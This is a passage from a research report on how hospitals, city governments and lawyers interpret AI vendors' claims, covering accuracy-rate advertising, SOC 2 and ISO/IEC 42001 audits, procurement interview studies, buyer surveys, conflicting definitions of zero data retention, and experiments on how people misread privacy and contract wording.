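Forrester warned its clients about "silent model downgrades", though the same report notes that Anthropic informs users. The downgrade is visible in Anthropic's apps. In another vendor's AI product, that vendor decides what users see, so some buyers may well get a silent downgrade. Forrester's stronger point is that buyers depend on the control behind these downgrades but don't operate it, because Anthropic alone sets its scope and sensitivity.

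Test scores can also hide the restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table that mostly compares Fable 5.2 with other models, but the table's cybersecurity scores, including 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, are for Mythos 5.2. A security team that bought Fable because of that score would find that an older model handled part of its work. The difference between Fable and Mythos is small in other fields. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A buyer can learn more by running a week of its staff's questions through the product and counting how many go to a different model.

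### Accuracy rates and the Pieces settlement

An accuracy rate comes closer to what a hospital wants to know, but the seller usually calculates it. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospitals' electronic records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 and a "critical" one below 0.001%. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are the same, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. A reader can't tell from the phrases how "critical" differs from "severe", or whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or individual facts.

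Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated, and his office announced a settlement on 18 September 2024 in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*. The office alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

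Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement covered only that rate, and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said it had not agreed to a financial settlement. The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises the state that it will follow certain rules. It runs for five years, though Pieces said the Attorney General could rescind it on request after one year.

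The main rule concerns advertising. Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The Attorney General, quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, says Pieces must also ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products.

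The settlement did not establish whether the rates were right. Rates this low are hard to prove. If severe errors occur at random, a company would have to find none in about 300,000 checked outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Kelley Drye suggests that buyers turn the settlement's terms into questions for their suppliers. A hospital could start by asking how many outputs the seller checked, who checked them, and what counted as severe.

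The US Federal Trade Commission has acted on similar claims. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools and, the commission alleged, exaggerated how well they distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited independent testing that put the accuracy on general text at 53%, and alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Similarly, an error rate that a seller measured on routine discharges may not hold when a hospital uses the product in intensive care.

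### SOC 2 reports

Sellers often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified", but a SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate. An accounting firm writes the report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the firm's opinion can be partly unfavourable. A Type 1 report covers whether a supplier had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically 6 to 12 months according to *SOC 2 Report*, a guide from the compliance firm CertPro.

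In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier writes a description of its system. Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a model document, shows that the auditor then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments. If the supplier promised to keep prompts for no more than 30 days, the auditor can at most check the controls against that promise, and doesn't decide whether 30 days is too long.

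Scytale's *SOC 2 Report Examples* explains that every SOC 2 report must cover security, but the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria that specifically concern disposing of confidential or personal information belong to the confidentiality and privacy categories. A buyer who treats a security-only report as proof that a supplier deletes prompts on time is therefore probably relying on something the auditor never tested.

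ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on a British cloud-services company, covers only security, from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. The company's earlier report, *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023), covered just six months. The dates and scope appear at the front, so a buyer can check them in a minute. A buyer who received the 2025 report in December 2026 would need further evidence for the 16 months after July 2025.

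A report on an AI vendor may also leave out the controls of its subcontractors, including the company that runs the model. A law firm could then have a clean report on the vendor's storage but no evidence about the model provider that receives the firm's leases. Reports also usually list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, and the auditor assumes that the customer operates them.

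None of the five categories covers whether a language model gives good answers. "Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately for its stated purpose, though the name may suggest that it covers answer quality too. An auditor could confirm that the software handled every request for a discharge letter without checking whether the letters were medically correct.

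### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and effects on people, and correcting problems it finds. The International Organization for Standardization co-publishes the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates after an audit. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

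The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving others out. A buyer should ask for both documents, because an organisation could have the team that builds one product certified and sell the buyer a different product.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. Two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one's software made ten times as many mistakes, provided both had assessed the risk and followed their own procedures. A certificate can also outlast the products it originally covered. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, well over a year before it released Fable 5. The yearly audits should pick up changes in how the company manages new models, but they don't test each model.

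### Whether certificates are empty

Critics often say that companies simply buy these documents. The supplier chooses the audit's scope and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by being too strict. Audits are also expensive, so a small AI vendor can have good security but no report.

A Type 2 report is hard to fake because the auditor has to examine evidence from the whole period it covers, for example on whether the supplier removed former employees' access. The report describes the tests and their results, including failures, so a buyer can see that a control failed in, say, 3 of 25 cases and ask what the supplier did about it. A SOC 3 report, the shorter version that suppliers can publish freely, leaves out the tests and their results. According to Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's assertion, a short description of the system and the auditor's opinion.

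An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence about how an organisation manages AI risks than about any particular product. It shows that an outside auditor found people responsible for those risks and a working process for dealing with them, and that the organisation has agreed to let auditors return. A hospital would have trouble checking that from a sales call.

Both documents also involve more independent checking than most other claims a buyer will see. Pieces, for example, calculated its own hallucination rate, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached the next tier of its policy. So the best independent evidence a hospital is likely to get from an AI vendor is about how the vendor protects patients' records. To find out whether the discharge letters are accurate, the hospital will probably need its own clinicians to check a sample.

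## What is known about how procurement and legal staff read AI vendors' claims

A hospital's procurement and legal staff can't check a promise about data retention the way its clinicians can check a sample of discharge letters, so they mostly have to rely on what the AI vendor writes. The closest research on how they read such claims is two interview studies of American local governments, one with ten public employees and one with 19. None of the interviewees worked in a legal department, so the evidence about lawyers comes from surveys, remarks in studies of other subjects, and the guides that regulators and vendors write for them.

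### What vendors wrote on a government form

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet. Its 23 open questions cover topics such as how a system works, what data went into it, how well it performs and who oversees it. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry. It reviews them mainly for completeness, so each agency has to judge the answers for itself.

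Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They interviewed nine people from vendors in addition to the ten public employees. Two of the researchers scored each sheet separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. A sheet got one point on a topic for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for substantive information.

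Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks on intended use. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark and 10 got the middle one. One low-scoring vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors that gave numbers had usually tested on private data. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a city can't compare with other results.

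These scores are weaker evidence about privacy commitments than they might seem. The training-data question covers what the vendor used to build its model, not whether it will also train on the city's own files. A vendor with the lowest score could still have an excellent no-training clause in its contract. The team chose expert scorers because it doubted that procurement staff had the technical knowledge to assess vendors' claims. That doubt is reasonable, but the study therefore measured what the sheets contained, not what a procurement officer would take them to mean.

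The interviews help explain why the answers are so thin. Vendors wanted to sell, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. They also held back details because competitors can read the forms. Public employees wanted to judge whether a system was good enough for a particular use, and most vendors supported more rigorous evaluation in principle. People on both sides treated the form as the start of a working relationship, in which a weak answer leads to a follow-up question. One city's finance specialist wanted to hear how a product would solve a problem, not how it worked.

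Vendors' claims can serve both as advertising and as evidence for risk assessments, and these purposes conflict. One vendor wrote that its design ensures customers can use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically". Most readers would discount that sentence in an advertisement, but an official who has to complete the safety column of a risk assessment might copy it into the form.

When vendors' answers are inconclusive, agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign of good practice. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that agencies have no comparable certificates for bias or a model's behaviour, among other things, so they still depend on what vendors choose to disclose about them.

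Some gaps arose simply because the vendor didn't know the answer. Many vendors build on a model from a provider such as OpenAI, and they told the researchers that they couldn't find out what data the provider had trained it on. Interviewees suggested adding standard answers for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT". Buyers have no reason to accept the same excuse about retention from a vendor that has its own account with the provider, because the vendor can look up whether zero data retention (ZDR) is on for that account.

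In-house lawyers seem to have similar trouble. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), a law firm's account of two July 2026 roundtables, reports that buyers too often find that vendors can't answer basic questions about their own products. The GovAI vendors may be better than average, because they chose to join a coalition that promotes disclosure.

### Who reviews a claim in a city government

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation, though a director of procurement, a sourcing specialist and a vendor manager also took part. The sample leaned towards large cities, which probably have more specialists than most.

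In a full tender, many people read the vendor's proposal. In one city, ten employees scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team and the plan, then picked three vendors to give live demonstrations. Procurement staff help with the tender, lawyers help with the contract, and technology staff review the product, although some cities let departments skip the technology review.

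Technology reviewers commonly check security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Most interviewees did not mention data privacy when describing their review criteria, and those who did came from a few cities. One privacy specialist said her organisation's focus on privacy had led her to ask vendors about training data and consent. Cities may therefore differ widely in how carefully they read a no-training promise.

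Cities that asked vendors good questions often couldn't use the answers. Jennifer, a privacy manager given a pseudonym by the researchers, used the example of asking for an R-squared value, which measures how closely a statistical model fits its data. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she asked. Data retention periods raise a milder version of this problem. "30 days" is easy to understand, but staff still need to know which copies it covers and whether it is acceptable for, say, a child-welfare file.

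Other staff didn't know what to ask. One procurement specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Another employee's team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information. At the time of these interviews, more than two years ago, only three of the seven cities had changed their procurement practices for AI, so staff have presumably learned a good deal since.

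### Purchases that skip review

Much of the AI that cities use never goes to tender. City rules let employees buy cheap products at their own discretion, often with a government payment card. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another, departments face little oversight on purchases below a five-figure sum. Cities accept the vendor's terms for these products without negotiating. Cities can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without adding terms of their own.

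Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews, not a count of purchases, that cities acquire most of their AI through such routes. If they're right, the person who reads the vendor's commitment is often a clerk with a payment card and little time. One IT director recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool, which could have exposed residents' information to a vendor that might use it to improve its models. Consumer terms, which often allow training on users' data by default, are also most likely to apply when employees sign up individually.

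University staff have noticed the same risk, and one piece of advice to colleagues in the EDUCAUSE poll was not to buy an AI tool on a purchasing card without formal review. The poll also suggests that many institutions review a product only once. Among respondents whose procurement process covered AI, only 36% said their institution re-examined products for new functions after buying them. A May 2026 workshop report from techUK, a British trade body, carried by Wired-Gov, describes suppliers regularly switching on AI inside products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. In such cases the buyer may never have seen any commitment about the AI.

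Some city staff asked vendors the right question without success. Two of the 19 described vendors that wouldn't reveal whether they would train models on city data, and three described vendors that refused to let the city opt out of such training. One city, whose policy required AI reviewers to approve each purchase, declined to buy from a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

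Buyers may be unable to check a vendor's promise even when they understand it. For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), Kelso, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven American universities about buying educational software. The universities relied largely on questionnaires that vendors filled in about themselves and had no authority to assess the vendors' own suppliers. If a contract required the vendor to delete the university's data when it ended, the university could get at most a written statement that the vendor had done so.

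### Surveys of confidence and one test of knowledge

Surveys reach many more buyers than interviews do. The largest recent one is Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study*. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* and Rev's *AI Is Everywhere in Law* are surveys of lawyers. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* is unusual because its questions had right and wrong answers.

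| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's business | Closest question, in paraphrase | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Over 5,200 IT and security staff with privacy duties in 12 countries, September 2025 | Networking and security products | Have generative AI providers been transparent about how their tools use data? | 81% said yes | Confidence |
| Law360 | 506 attorneys, 111 of them in-house, November 2025 to January 2026 | Legal news | Have you had any training in AI? | 34% of law-firm attorneys had none | Training received |
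| Rev | Legal professionals | Transcription software | What makes an AI vendor secure enough? | 56% wanted no use of client data for training or external purposes | Preference |
| EY | 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 21 countries, summer 2025 | Auditing and consulting | Which controls suit each of five AI risks? | 12% got all five right | Knowledge of risk controls |

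The 81% of Cisco's respondents who called their AI providers transparent could include many who have misread their provider's terms. Someone who has seen only the words "zero data retention" on a sales page can sincerely call the provider transparent. Only 55% of respondents said their organisation requires clear contract terms on matters such as data ownership. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of respondents called their providers transparent without requiring such terms.

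Cisco mostly summarises its questions, and it describes the one about contracts in two ways. Its executive summary refers to terms on ownership, responsibility and liability, but a later chapter refers to ownership, usage rights and intellectual property. A company whose contracts cover usage rights but not liability could answer yes to one version and no to the other.

Seventy-three percent of respondents also reported actively verifying and monitoring outside tools. The survey doesn't show what this involved, and at the universities Kelso and colleagues studied, checking a vendor largely meant reading its questionnaire. Of Cisco's respondents, 96% said that independent privacy certifications play an important role in choosing vendors, so the shortcut that city governments use seems to be common in business too.

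EY's test comes closest of the four to measuring understanding, although it didn't cover retention or training promises. Chief information officers and chief technology officers did best, with about a quarter getting all five answers right, compared with 11% of chief risk officers and 6% of chief executives. EY reports no result for general counsel, the executives most likely to read a data processing agreement.

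The executives may have got most of the individual answers right, even though only 12% got all five. Someone who picked the right control about 65% of the time would get all five right about 12% of the time, if each answer were independent of the others. In its press release, EY (2025) obscured this by saying only that 12% had answered correctly. EY also sells advice on managing AI risks, and it decided which answers were right.

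The surveys of lawyers are less directly relevant. In Law360's survey, the share of law-firm attorneys with no AI training fell from 45% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, but a course on writing prompts would count as training and teach them nothing about data retention. Rev's result suggests that most lawyers want providers to promise not to train models on their data, but it doesn't show whether they know that such a promise still allows the provider to store their files.

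### Lawyers and the word "closed"

Interviews on other subjects offer limited evidence of how lawyers describe vendors' promises. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one public defender wanted a "closed universe" in which to give a tool as much information as possible, and another knew of law firms that had bought "closed versions of ChatGPT". In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), one legal expert insisted that vendors not train outside models on the organisation's data, and another questioned whether AI systems were truly closed.

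Providers don't generally define "closed" in their contracts, and a lawyer could mean several things by it:

- The provider doesn't train on the data.
- The provider doesn't keep the data.
- No other customer shares the same servers.
- The data never leaves the lawyer's own premises.

OpenAI normally promises not to train on conversations in business versions of ChatGPT, but the conversations still go to its servers, and it normally stores them. One public defender said it would be nice to use AI without taking any data "offsite", which no ordinary ChatGPT plan allows. If a colleague called ChatGPT "closed", that lawyer could wrongly conclude that it keeps data onsite.

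The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers, explains that customers of a cloud service often share most of its components, with only software keeping their data apart. It considers isolated systems more suitable for highly sensitive data, though they cost more. Neither ZDR nor a no-training clause requires a vendor to provide an isolated system.

A few remarks can't show how many lawyers use "closed" this way, but they suggest that a test of lawyers' understanding should let them describe a promise in their own words. A multiple-choice question built on the providers' categories could miss this confusion.

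### Guides that define zero data retention differently

A lawyer or procurement officer who looks up zero data retention (ZDR) will find conflicting definitions. Illinois's lawyer regulator, the ARDC, designed its guide, which took effect on 1 October 2025, with solo and small-firm lawyers in mind. These lawyers may have no IT department to correct a mistake. The ARDC's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the guide as nonbinding, but a cautious lawyer will probably follow it anyway.

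ARDC treats storage by the model and abuse monitoring as separate settings, which helps explain the guide's warning that abuse monitoring logs can survive Zero Data Retention (ZDR). It adds that people may read the logs, and that some providers let approved customers disable them or run them in a "Zero Data Retention mode". ARDC therefore uses the same term for two settings, and a lawyer who has secured one may not have the other.

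Commercial guides give further definitions of zero data retention (ZDR). They include *Zero data retention AI* from Decagon, which sells customer-service agents; *Zero Data Retention* from Propel Software, which makes product-management software; and *Zero data retention*, an entry on the reference site TrustAtlas. GC AI, which sells an AI assistant to in-house lawyers, explains the term in its product documentation. These pages are examples of what buyers may read and are not authoritative on what a provider's ZDR covers. The last two rows of the table give the providers' own terms for comparison.

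| Source | Can customer content stay in abuse monitoring records under ZDR? | Can metadata stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois ARDC | Yes, often for 30 days, unless the provider disables the logs | No separate treatment of metadata |
| Decagon | No | No in the definition, yes further down the page |
| Propel Software | Possibly, under separate contract terms | Not addressed |
| TrustAtlas | No | Yes, in shortened form |
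| GC AI | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| OpenAI's terms | No, apart from rare image and file cases | Apparently yes |
| Anthropic's terms | Yes, up to two years if its systems flag the content | Yes, including classifier results |

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant about a poisoning case and the question triggers a safety classifier. The provider keeps no record of any kind under Decagon's definition, may keep a trimmed log entry without the question under TrustAtlas' definition, and may keep the question itself in a log for a month under the Illinois regulator's. OpenAI's published terms exclude the question from its logs but seem to allow a record that the classifier fired. Anthropic may keep the question for up to two years. A lawyer who relied on the Illinois guide would therefore overestimate what OpenAI keeps and underestimate how long Anthropic may keep the question.

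Decagon contradicts itself on metadata. In its opening sentence, it rules out storing metadata or using data for abuse monitoring, but it later explains that audit logs typically record the time, the model version and the amount of text, which allows billing and abuse detection. Someone who copied the opening sentence into a list of requirements would be asking for something Decagon itself describes as atypical.

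Decagon also warns that most major providers may use standard API data to improve their models unless the customer opts out, which is the opposite of the largest providers' default. A buyer who believed the warning might pay for ZDR to get a protection that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary business contracts already include.

GC AI's page is the most reassuring of the group and the least specific. The company tells in-house lawyers that zero data retention (ZDR) "eliminates risks of data breaches or unauthorized access", then says a few lines later that ZDR reduces those risks. The second claim is correct, because attackers can still target data in transit or any copy that GC AI holds. The company has ZDR agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but for Google it cites only a promise not to train on customer data. A hurried reader could easily conclude that all three providers store nothing.

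Propel Software covers the exceptions better. It warns that a provider may waive abuse monitoring, automate it without keeping records, or handle it under separate terms, and it advises buyers to find out which applies. It also says there has historically been a wide gap between what buyers assume happens to their data and what actually happens. The page cites no evidence for this, though it may well be true.

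Commercial pages can be specific. Vaquill's *Where your legal AI data actually goes*, also from a seller of legal AI, lists training and retention terms for each provider and each way of accessing its models. It gives the date of the OpenAI page it used for the training entry, so a lawyer could check the claim.

The guides also differ in the questions they suggest. Decagon tells procurement teams to ask whether a vendor supports ZDR contracts, whether its infrastructure enforces them, and whether its suppliers are bound by them. A vendor could truthfully answer yes to the first question even if the buyer's own account had ZDR switched off. TrustAtlas suggests a question that a vendor can't answer with a yes, which is what the vendor keeps for security or abuse purposes and for how long.

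A careful reader could look up zero data retention (ZDR) on these pages and still learn the wrong definition. Nobody has measured how many buyers read the pages or what they remember afterwards.

### What remains untested

None of this research tested the phrases themselves, so nobody knows how often professional buyers misread them, or whether buyers more often trust the promises too much or too little. Lawyers might do much better than procurement staff, though they might do worse on the technical parts, such as the difference between a log and a saved conversation.

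The interviews also can't show whether a city misread a vendor's terms or accepted them for another reason. A city might accept a vague retention clause because its staff misunderstood it, because nobody read it, or because the vendor refused to change it. The signed contract looks the same in all three cases, but clearer wording would mainly help the staff who misunderstood. Cities whose employees buy AI on payment cards need a rule about who reads the terms, while those dealing with a vendor that won't change its terms need to be able to refuse the contract.

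## Experiments on how people, lawyers and judges understand privacy and contract wording

Some of the city staff who accepted vague retention clauses presumably read them first and thought they understood them. Experiments on other kinds of wording give some idea of how easily such readers misunderstand what they read. Researchers have tested how ordinary people understand privacy policies, browser notices and insurance contracts, and a few have put similar questions to judges or lawyers. None of these experiments used a phrase like "zero data retention" or recruited procurement staff, so applying them to AI purchases involves some guesswork.

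### Privacy policies and the terms in them

In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked three groups of readers nine basic questions about what the same set of privacy policies said on collecting, using and keeping data. The policies came from online shops and from news and entertainment companies. The readers were privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and stood in for typical internet users.

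Experts, students and crowd workers largely agreed about some statements on data collection and deletion, but disagreed most about data sharing. The experts' answers differed from those of the other two groups, and the experts also disagreed among themselves. Reidenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which even trained readers can't resolve.

Promises about deletion may be easier to understand than promises about "sharing", because deletion is a fairly simple event, while sharing depends on who counts as an outsider. If so, buyers should understand a promise to delete logs after 30 days reasonably well. Zero data retention (ZDR) is harder to understand because its meaning depends on which company makes the promise and which other companies handle the data.

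In *Defining Privacy*, Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand individual terms in privacy policies. They collected 57 technical terms from the policies of popular websites and apps, and asked people in a pilot study to define them in their own words. They then used the wrong definitions as the wrong options in a multiple-choice survey of 800 American crowd workers, which focused on 20 terms that people seemed to misunderstand. On average, respondents got 40% of the questions right and 49% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to the other 11%.

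Several of the terms also appear in AI providers' commitments, or resemble words that do.

| Term | Mistake | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | Thought it guarantees protection, confidentiality or consent | 71% |
| Data use policy, another name for the same document | Chose a wrong definition | 39% |
| Local storage, which means storage on the user's own device | Thought the data stays on the company's premises or in the user's local area | 67% |
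| Metadata | Missed at least one of five examples, such as the time of a message | 80% |
| De-identified information | Did not recognise that it can sometimes be traced to a person | 60% |
| End-to-end encryption | Thought the company could read the messages | 21% |

Far fewer people misunderstood the same document when it was called a "data use policy" rather than a "privacy policy". This is the most useful result for anyone who names a commitment. The mistake about "local storage" resembles the trouble that lawyers have with "closed" versions of ChatGPT, since in both cases an ordinary word suggests a physical place.

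Respondents also rated how comfortable they would be with various practices, from 1 to 5. Each practice appeared once under its technical name and once in plain words. For "metadata", average comfort fell from 2.71 to 2.36 when the policy listed the types of data to be collected. For "encryption", it rose from 2.84 to 3.45 when the policy explained the word. The researchers warn against reading much into the size of these changes, but the directions were clear. A technical term can make people too relaxed or too worried, depending on how they misunderstand it.

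Both effects seem likely with ZDR. A law firm might accept that a provider keeps "metadata", then object when it learns that this could include classifier results. A hospital might refuse a "24-hour key/value cache" of patients' prompts, then accept it after an engineer explains what the cache holds.

These policies may have confused people simply because they were long or technical. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, Korunovska and colleagues (2020) used a simple policy instead. They invited 214 regular Facebook users to join a new social network, which was made up, and showed them a policy they couldn't skip, which was more protective for some participants than for others. Half the participants still misunderstood it. When the policy allowed secondary uses of their data, people remembered it as more protective than it was, and they uploaded more.

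That experiment suggests that shortening a promise isn't enough to prevent misreading. It also suggests a problem after signing. A developer who decides in November whether to upload client files is probably working from memory of terms that a colleague read in March. If people come to remember privacy terms as more reassuring than they are, the developer will upload more than the terms justify.

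### Private browsing

An experiment on private browsing, which Chrome calls Incognito, comes closest to testing a promise like zero data retention (ZDR). In this mode, a browser doesn't keep the user's history and cookies on the device after the session, but this doesn't affect what websites, employers or internet providers record. ZDR similarly limits what one company keeps, though its name could easily suggest more.

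Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, asked 460 American crowd workers to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each participant read one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from six real browsers, with the name changed. The researchers wrote the thirteenth to be as uninformative as possible, and it said little more than that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, 14 of which had the same correct answer for every browser.

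People who read the empty text, which explained nothing, got 10.4 of those 14 right on average. Only two of the 12 real explanations did significantly better. Readers of Chrome's desktop text averaged 11.1, and readers of the version it had recently replaced averaged 11.3. Each text had only about 35 readers, so the study could have missed modest improvements from the others.

The most common serious mistake, made by 56% of participants, was believing that Google would not save searches made in private mode while the user was logged in to a Google account. Most of them reasoned that private mode doesn't save search history. That is true of the browser's history, but private mode doesn't affect the history Google keeps. A law firm partner makes the same kind of mistake if they hear that the model provider keeps nothing and conclude that the AI vendor keeps nothing either.

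Other participants thought that private mode would stop an employer from tracking them on its own network (37%) or give better protection against viruses (27%). About half underestimated the mode's privacy, thinking the browser would still list the files they had downloaded in it, which most browsers don't do.

Chrome's text said what the browser would and would not save, and listed who might still see the user's activity, including websites and employers. This looks like a good model for a ZDR notice, but the evidence is modest. Chrome's readers scored less than one question out of 14 higher than readers of the empty text, and the desktop texts of Firefox and Brave gave similar warnings but did not do significantly better than the empty text. Leaving out the warnings did seem to do harm. Readers of Firefox's mobile text, which omitted them, did significantly worse than readers of its desktop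 text on questions about tracking by employers, internet providers and governments.

Readers of the mobile version of Opera's heading, "Your secrets are safe", averaged 9.9, slightly below the empty text, though the difference could be due to chance. According to Science News' *Private web browsing doesn't mean no one is watching*, the researchers advise companies to avoid vague, sweeping promises like this. Salesforce and Harvey make a more specific promise when they advertise zero retention by their model suppliers. But "zero" is sweeping, and a reader who sees it without the name of the company it applies to could easily apply it to everyone involved.

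Participants could reopen the explanation at any time, but those who did so more often didn't score significantly higher. Access to the terms may not help much if readers don't know that they have misunderstood them. A later study, *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, also found that most participants misunderstood what the mode does. It attributed this partly to browser interfaces that broke well-established design guidelines.

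### Pollution, earth movement and false consensus

False consensus bias is the tendency to believe that most people share one's own view when they do not. A buyer who feels sure what a phrase means, and assumes that everyone else reads it the same way, has no reason to ask about it.

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) explains why people overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract's words. People agree on whether a word applies in typical cases but disagree about borderline ones. The paper describes an earlier experiment on the word "lie" by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. In one story, a sports fan plans to skip work for a championship game and calls in sick, then discovers that his slight stomach ache is food poisoning. Of 67 people, 57% said he had lied, 31% said he had not, and the rest couldn't decide.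 All 67 agreed that a man who ate a cake and denied it had lied.

"Retention" also has borderline cases. A provider that stores the text of a prompt in a database for a year clearly retains it. A cache of numbers computed from the prompt and held in memory for an hour is less clear, like the fan with food poisoning. Providers disagree about whether caching is compatible with zero retention, so their customers probably do too. It is similarly unclear whether "training" includes evaluation, or teaching a classifier to detect abuse from customers' prompts.

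Solan and colleagues tested contract language with two stories based on real insurance disputes. In one, workers who test sandblasting equipment get a lung disease from inhaling contaminated sand, and the insurance claim depends on whether "pollution" caused the injury. In the other, a ski lodge uses dynamite to level some ground and the shock damages a neighbour's house, so the claim depends on whether this counts as "earth movement". The researchers recruited 120 people from a queue at a park refreshment stand and gave each person one of the stories. They asked whether the term applied, and how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

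For half the participants, a "yes" meant that the insurance company had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the company didn't. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so they don't seem to reflect sympathy for one side. The researchers then gave 64 state and federal judges at a conference the version in which "yes" meant no payment. The table shows the share who chose each answer, followed in brackets by the average share that those people expected to agree with them. Judges estimated how many other judges would agree.

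| Readers and story | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, pollution | 45% (61%) | 42% (63%) | 13% (38%) | 19 points |
| Lay people, earth movement | 40% (67%) | 40% (63%) | 20% (37%) | 24 points |
| Judges, pollution | 12% (70%) | 61% (69%) | 27% (77%) | 26 points |
| Judges, earth movement | 23% (71%) | 71% (73%) | 7% (79%) | 15 points |

The lay readers split almost evenly, but each side believed that a clear majority agreed with it. They were also confident in their answers, and in the pollution story 54 of 60 were at least moderately sure.

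The judges agreed with each other more than the lay readers did. Judges in the majority estimated that agreement fairly well, but those in the minority did very badly. The four judges who thought the sand was pollution expected, on average, about 70% of their colleagues to say the same, when the true figure was 12%. The judges' average error on this story was larger than the lay readers', mainly because the nine undecided judges expected 77% of other judges to be undecided too. Judges also overestimated how many lay people would agree with them. Those who saw earth movement in the other story expected 72% of lay people to see it too, but 40% did.

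Suppose a hospital's lawyer assumes that "zero data retention" rules out a day-long cache, and its security reviewer assumes it allows one. These results suggest that each would expect most people to agree with them, and neither would raise the matter at the meeting. The hospital could then sign the contract without noticing that the two disagree.

The study was small and used only two words, chosen because courts had already disagreed about them, so it can't show how often contract wording divides readers. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger version with 1,380 lay people, no judges, and 25 terms from consumer insurance. In the cases designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement by 15 points on average.

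The replication is especially relevant to AI contracts because its policies defined their terms. One policy covered "Wind Damage", defined as damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the controversial case, a strong wind drives waves from a lake into a house. The definition settles the wind speed but not whether damage done by the waves is damage "from" the wind. Similarly, when a provider defines zero data retention (ZDR) but allows itself to keep data where "reasonably necessary" to protect its services, part of the uncertainty lies in what the exception covers.

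Participants also leaned towards finding claims covered. When the researchers thought a claim was clearly covered, 89% of participants agreed, but only 72% agreed when the researchers thought a claim clearly wasn't covered. Participants may have leaned this way because they felt sorry for a policyholder with a damaged roof. If buyers read a provider's promises as generously, they would more often trust the provider too much than too little, though nobody has tested this.

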